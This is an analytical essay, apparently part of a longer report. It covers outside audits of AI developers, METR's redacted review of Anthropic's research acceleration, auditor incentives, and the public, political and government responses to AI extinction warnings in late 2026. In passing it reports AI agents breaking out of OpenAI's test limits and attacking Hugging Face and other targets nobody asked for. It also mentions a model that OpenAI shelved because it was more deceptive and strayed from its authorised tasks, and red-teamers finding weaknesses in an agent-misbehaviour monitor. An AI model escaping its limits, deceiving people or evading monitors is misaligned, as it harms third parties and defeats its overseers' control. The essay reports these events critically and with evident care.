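METR's work at Anthropic tested a claim meant to reassure. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR was able to read the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below 2 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

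METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement may have been literally true, but readers could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97. That difference would matter to someone deciding how urgently to prepare for AI that improves itself.

On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate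 of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing suggests that the review had some influence, although Anthropic may have been about to reach this conclusion anyway.

This was METR's second criticism of an Anthropic risk report that year. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model.

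### How firm is METR's own estimate?

For its November assessment, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

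| Basis of the estimate | Recent progress as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; anything from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. The table leaves little doubt that Anthropic sped up, but "twice as fast" is more precise than what METR claimed.

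Most readers saw the finding without these qualifications. The summary of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story on Scripps News, described Anthropic as developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago" but left out that the estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than research as a whole. MacKenzie's idea that people at a middle distance from research are more certain about it also applies to outside checks.

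### Evidence that only METR saw

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could state its main conclusions freely. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any finding depended significantly on them. A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

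Anthropic said the information it removed could help other AI developers move faster. People worried about a race to build powerful AI may consider that a good reason, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one. Outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more without seeing the removed information.

The redactions matter because some outsiders might reach a different estimate if they had the data. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Without the data, readers can only accept METR's judgment or ignore it, whereas anyone can download Waymo's crash data and argue about the right comparison with human drivers.

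Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 asking to see the full version. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

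White wrote on December 4, and Byrne (2026) answered the same day. Byrne accepted that Anthropic might have to withhold commercial secrets from publication, but saw no reason it could not show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11. His proposal would address Anthropic's stated worry about competitors unless the document leaked, which is a real risk. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

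Anthropic also decides which outsiders can test its models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a British government safety institute for testing. Five months earlier, AISI's tests had supported the company's warning about Mythos. The refusal does not mean that the newer model was unsafe, but a developer is least likely to agree to a voluntary check when it expects an unwelcome result.

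### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the limits of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR briefly and independently investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Its task was to establish what had happened, which is more definite than judging whether a future risk is low.

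Outsiders had reason to want this, since Cruise had shown three years earlier what can happen when officials first hear about an accident from the company responsible. But METR had no legal power to demand evidence from OpenAI, whereas the federal investigators who reconstructed the 2018 crash in Tempe could legally demand it from Uber.

In October, according to METR's list of its work, one METR employee and one from a second research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several previously unknown weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. These exercises are close to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind in 2020, because an attacker can disprove the claim that a monitor will catch a misbehaving agent.

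The break-in also led politicians to question voluntary arrangements. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether the government still thought companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient. She also complained that the chairman of a British research agency intended to keep that post while taking a senior job at Anthropic. Few people understand AI well enough to check it, and the companies want to hire them.

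### Who should pay the checker?

Organisations often pay the financial auditors and pollution inspectors who examine them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines how this affects auditors' honesty in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for smoke particles. When the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59% did.

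An auditor's approval was therefore very weak evidence that a factory met the limit. Out of 100 factories, 41 met it, but about 93 passed the audit. If all 41 were among those that passed, so were about 52 that exceeded the limit. A pass should then have raised an observer's confidence that a factory met the limit from 41% to only 44%.

The researchers then changed the rules for a random half of the factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False passes fell by about 80%. The factories in this group also reduced their pollution. Even if they hadn't, a pass would now have meant an 80% chance that a factory was clean.

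METR has dealt with one of these problems by taking no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. It reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in funding commitments in six months. Its critical reviews are also some evidence that it doesn't write what the companies it reviews want to hear. But Anthropic still chose the auditor, and a checker that depends on a company's invitation may hesitate to offend it, even if unpaid. The redactions also prevent anyone else from repeating the measurements.

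Other AI companies may do even less. Six of them have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. If each company chooses and pays its own auditors, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

### Expensive decisions

A developer can also make its concern for safety more believable by giving something up. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in September, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

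OpenAI's decision is hard to explain as promotion, because shelving a nearly finished product costs money and admitting that it was deceptive does not help a company's image. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself, so outsiders cannot judge how bad the model was or whether earlier models would have failed the same tests. The company also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which limited the cost. And after the July break-in, even a company that cared only about profit would have feared a second scandal.

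Anthropic took a similar step in November. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said the company was holding itself to a higher standard, not reacting to a particular incident. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

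The rise in the share price makes it less clear that the delay was a sacrifice. In the Bayesian model, an action is evidence that a developer is careful only if careful developers are more likely to take it than promoters are. Suppose a listener is 30% confident that a developer is careful. If 60% of careful developers would delay a model in such circumstances and only 10% of promoters would, a delay should raise that confidence to 72%. But if investors reward delays, more promoters will want to delay. If 40% of promoters would, the listener's confidence should rise only to 39%.

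The reward does not mean Anthropic is insincere. Investors may have thought a safer company was worth more, and markets that reward caution are useful whatever anyone's motives. Moving 100 skilled people to other work is also harder to fake than a late start, as long as outsiders can confirm it happened.

### Do outside checks make the public more trusting?

There is far less evidence about how the public reacts to outside checks than about how to carry them out. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an independent audit. The labels increased people's trust and willingness to use AI, especially where a mistake would be serious. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection more readily than those about how well the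 system worked.

Respondents in that survey judged imaginary situations and had no reason to doubt the auditor. Real labels may work less well once people have heard of an audit that missed something. Lax auditors can also issue labels, just as the auditors in Gujarat gave their clients certificates. If a label raises trust no matter how strict the audit was, companies will look for the most lenient auditor they can find.

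People may care about what a checker can do as well as what it knows. In Slovic's nuclear survey, nothing raised trust more than a local board that could close the plant. METR has no such authority under its arrangement with Anthropic. It can tell the public that the company may have crossed a warning threshold, but Anthropic decides what to do about it.

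## September to December 2026: extinction warnings, public opinion and government action

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". This warning was much blunter than METR's careful, partly redacted reviews of Anthropic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Within a week, the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower progress, and pollsters were asking Americans whether they believed these statements.

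### What Coxon claimed

Coxon had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. In Coxon's account, researchers saw the danger and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

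He was not an obvious authority on the subject. He worked on building models rather than on safety, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described him as a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months. Some critics said he had been there for six weeks.

His first post had 169 million views by September 13, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026). When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 complaining about safety, his post got 6 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about a similar resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. Views count how often a post appeared on a screen, so they measure attention rather than belief.

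### Why this warning spread

Axios notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and many others had been giving similar warnings for years. When an executive warns of catastrophe while building the technology, people may suspect that the warning is advertising. Coxon was leaving the industry, and he left Anthropic before his first shares there vested, so his warning was closer to a claim against his own interest. But his resignation can't fully explain why his warning drew more attention, because Leike and Sharma had also resigned and far fewer people noticed.

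Paddo's explanation is that colleagues agreed in public this time. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger began his reply to Coxon with "Jacob is correct here" and estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the time called for "extreme caution".

These replies supported Coxon's claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone, since his colleagues were well placed to know what those people believed. The replies gave much weaker support to his claim that AI really is that dangerous, because his colleagues had mostly seen the same evidence as he had and discussed it with the same people.

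*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) puts more weight on timing. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He argues that by September, the July break-in at Hugging Face and a run of mathematical breakthroughs had dried the ground out. Some people inside the companies were already uneasy. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon resigned, a vice president of research at OpenAI wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

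Coxon had also arranged some publicity in advance. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and several people who work on AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. David Sacks, who had said in 2025 that the warnings were wrong, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Lambert thinks the publicity was ordinary press work and that nobody involved expected the response.

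One episode is too little evidence to separate these causes. But the break-in and the colleagues' replies are stronger explanations than the messenger's courage, because they were what differed from earlier resignations.

Lambert also shows that a listener can trust a speaker's sincerity and still reject the claim. He believes Coxon was sincere, but he thinks complete extinction is so unlikely that he sees no point in discussing it. He thinks the culture at the leading AI companies, especially Anthropic, distorts their employees' forecasts. He does take seriously the possibility that AI will cause smaller disasters, such as attacks on power or water systems.

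### Amodei's call to slow down

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026; reported in Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). He argued that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

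This warning is easier to check than most, because by September 2027 testers should have some idea whether models have the necessary abilities. But Amodei said only that such agents could be capable of it, so a year in which it doesn't happen would not prove him wrong.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

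Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in its 2023 letter. The models of that time could do little to deceive people or act independently, so researchers would have learned little by studying them for longer. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so extra time would now be useful.

Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him, though Altman soon added that "pacing" did not mean stopping. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but paddo objects that they agreed only about the danger. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei intended to keep building.

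Sacks drew a different conclusion from the same gap, writing that if the companies were frightened of their own models, they should slow down without demanding new laws first. Otherwise, he said, people would know that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a trick to influence the election. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes this alongside a similar remark from Vice President JD Vance, who said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop.

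The challenge is fair up to a point, and Anthropic partly met it in November by postponing training of its next model. But Sacks ignores the reason Amodei gave for wanting agreement, which is that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, and the danger would remain.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limiting how fast companies could let AI improve itself. He still thought a complete pause was neither possible nor desirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserted, without arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their job.

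### What Americans told pollsters

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on September 13–15. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, for a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

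These answers probably express alarm more than a considered forecast. Hashim and colleagues report that AI ranked 22nd among voters' concerns, about level with crime. If one adult in six really expected extinction, it should have ranked near the top. Some respondents may also have been thinking of the distant future.

In Politico's poll, about half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% called the warnings marketing. Hashim and colleagues reported another poll that week, in which 60% of voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers".

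Several pollsters asked whether AI was moving too fast. The table gives the figures Hendrix (2026) collected in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* and Pew Research Center's figures from Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) in *Americans and AI 2026*.

| Poll in 2026 | Sample | What it asked | Too fast, or should slow or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
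| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| Pew, February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% | – | – |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Should AI companies stop, slow, keep up or speed up development? | 55% | 68% | 41% |
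| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should they stop or slow work on powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% | – | – |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 82% | 59% |

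The CBS and Quinnipiac results differ by 22 points, although the polls were about a week apart. Sampling error, about three points in each poll, cannot explain that gap. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to slow down and a point at which companies could resume, which makes a delay sound more reasonable. The share who wanted to stop altogether was 30% in Quinnipiac's poll and 12% in CBS's. Quoting only one of these polls can make the public look either eager for a halt or fairly relaxed.

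Poll results are more consistent on what people want from government. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers. Two-thirds disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but about four in ten trusted neither party on the subject.

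CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported that most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on October 7 said the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations.

### Did September change people's minds?

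Coxon may not explain why a majority told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, because Pew had found almost the same share, 63%, seven months earlier. Unlike AP-NORC, Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among those who gave Pew an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", so the AP-NORC figure could represent a fall. More likely, some people who would have told Pew they were unsure chose "about right" to avoid the AP-NORC question.

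The polls of registered voters show the opposite change, from 59% in January to 71% in October, but Fox asked about the use of AI, while The Economist and YouGov asked about its advance. A person may be happy with how offices use chatbots and still be nervous about more advanced AI.

If concern did grow, it seems to have grown mainly among Democrats. In January, 64% of them told Fox that AI was moving too quickly, and the autumn polls with similar questions found 76% and 82%. The Republican figures were 54% in January, then 54% and 59%. Trump's rejection of a slowdown may have limited the rise in concern among his supporters, although differences between the pollsters and their samples could also explain the pattern.

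Democrats and Republicans had begun to diverge in their trust of AI companies before September. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans told Pew they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the figure had risen to 65% among Democrats and fallen to 53% among Republicans, though the national total was 59% both times.

Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI changed even more. The share of Democrats who lacked it rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans who did fell from 70% to 61%. Trump replaced Joe Biden between the two measurements. Many people were evidently judging who was in office, not just what regulators had done about AI.

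Gallup and Bentley University ask the same questions each year. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% said AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. The share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, after two years of improvement. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%. Because the survey is yearly, it cannot show the effect of one week in September.

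No respondent in these polls answered the same pollster's question both shortly before and shortly after Coxon resigned. The resignation clearly changed what people were talking about, but it is much less certain that it changed what they believed.

### Distrusting the companies and believing the warnings

Pew found that 59% had little confidence in AI companies, and Politico found that 63% saw a real risk of extinction. People may distrust the companies but believe their warnings, though the polls cannot show how many held both opinions because they questioned different people seven months apart.

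The polls do limit how many people could have held both views. If both figures applied to all adults in September, the two groups add up to 122%, so at least 22% of adults must have both distrusted the companies and seen the risk. The overlap could have been as high as 59%, if everyone who distrusted the companies also saw the risk. The polls therefore don't show whether most adults held both views.

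The limits are even looser for people who think the companies are sincere. If half of adults think the leaders mean what they say, as few as 9% of adults could be in both that half and the 59%.

Democrats were less confident than Republicans in the companies, and 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Distrust and fear were both more common on the Democratic side, which suggests that the same individuals held both views but does not prove it. A pollster could find out by putting both questions to the same people, and could learn more by asking them again after the next incident.

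A person could hold both views without contradiction. Pew asked about the companies' conduct, while Politico asked about danger and the leaders' honesty, and someone can believe a company is honest about a danger without approving of how it behaves. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone also has a strong reason to doubt that companies racing to build it are acting responsibly, which was Coxon's position.

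People who see a risk also did not necessarily get the idea from executives. A truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders mentioned *The Terminator*, a film from 1984. Others may have been thinking of the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved no forecast.

Disappointment with today's products evidently did not make most people dismiss the danger. According to Axios, many people find AI only modestly useful, as a better way to search the internet, while many of its builders fear a catastrophe. In the Bayesian example, a weak product should make warnings that depend on powerful AI less credible. Summer news about AI agents breaking into computers could have outweighed that effect, or people may judge the chatbot they use separately from the machines they imagine, but the polls included no question that would distinguish these explanations.

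### Why people distrust the companies

Some critics of Anthropic blame its warnings for the public's dislike of AI and want the company to advertise the benefits instead. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced on August 16, three weeks before Coxon resigned, Amodei replied that the problem was "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that people had distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and that AI was only the latest case. He thought promises to cure cancer had become a cliché that most people found deceptive, and that actually curing it would work better.

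Pew's unchanged 59% is consistent with deep-rooted distrust. The Gallup figures fit less well, since trust in businesses' use of AI rose for two years before it slipped, and the party figures changed quickly. To test Amodei's explanation properly, a pollster would have to compare trust in AI companies with trust in banks or drug companies over a long period.

This explanation is also convenient for Amodei, because it means his own warnings are not to blame. But he went on to say that the most accurate criticism of companies like his was that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". That admission is harder to dismiss. Amodei had made such promises himself, and he was unusually direct in saying that missing them had reduced trust in the industry. He offered no evidence that it had, and none of the polls asked people why they lacked confidence.

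His critics in Washington think the warnings themselves are deceptive. Sacks had earlier blamed campaigners for the public's dislike of AI, and in September he treated the leaders' alarm as a political manoeuvre. The 26% who told Politico's pollsters that the warnings were marketing may agree with him. They were outnumbered by about two to one, but these questions measure only what people think the leaders' motives are.

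### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

Politicians reacted to Coxon within a day. Axios reports that Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described "a blind race to build a death machine first", and that Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses competition with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, another Democratic senator, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and tests.

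Trump refused, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he also said "we can put guardrails". On social media he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

What governments did over the following months varied a great deal in legal force.

| 2026 | Action | Legal force by December 5 |
|---|---|---|
| September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None; Congress has not passed it |
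| September 29 | Trump and AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in | A court could impose penalties or orders |
| November | The Chinese Communist Party journal Qiushi warns of a threat to human survival | None; a statement |
| December 3 | The White House announces deadlines under the accord | Voluntary |

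The accord gave Trump guardrails without slowing AI development. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

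On the day he signed the accord, Trump also issued a binding executive order that told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change its legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The accord's content is the clearest sign that the September warnings influenced it. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators on September 12, and he writes that the accord, signed 17 days later, advocated similar steps across the industry. But the break-in had already worried Washington, and both the proposal and the accord may have drawn on earlier discussions. The accord was also easy for Trump to accept, since the companies had already asked for more oversight than it provided.

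The congressional elections due on November 3 gave both parties another reason to respond. According to Hendrix, Democrats used Trump's resistance to regulation against his party. Hashim and colleagues describe Republicans in close races who distanced themselves from Trump, including Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan who said "we must slow down development of AI". But AI ranked 22nd among voters' concerns, so candidates had more reason to mention it in a speech than to fight over a law.

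### A ban, a lawsuit and an essay from Beijing

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain traits leading towards it. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the act would cover existing systems. In November, Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

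Although Sanders said the day after Coxon resigned that he would soon introduce legislation, paddo notes that he was already drafting it, and Axios reports that he had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. The resignation probably helped him attract attention to a policy he had chosen earlier, but it did not produce the votes to pass the bill.

California's lawsuit has a much plainer cause: the July attack, which the state claims was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A court can examine what OpenAI's agents did and what the company had done to prevent it, but could do very little with Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction. The suit is the only action in the table that could force a developer to change its behaviour, although that will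 take a judgment or a settlement.

The elections probably don't explain the lawsuit, because California filed it thirteen days after the vote. The warnings may have made the lawsuit more popular, but the break-in gave the state grounds to sue.

In Beijing, Qiushi published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

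American elections cannot have had much influence on Qiushi, and its reference to models escaping constraints sounds more like a response to incidents than to a resignation. Outsiders can only guess, because the party does not explain how it chooses such language.

The essay bears on Trump's main argument against slowing down, which is that China would not. If China's leaders share the fear, an agreement is more feasible. But a government behind in a race gains if its rival slows down, so China has a reason to issue such warnings whether or not it believes them. The two governments have taken one small practical step. Amodei notes that during a Chinese state visit in September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. How each government uses the hotline after the next accident will be better evidence of what it believes than an essay in a party journal.
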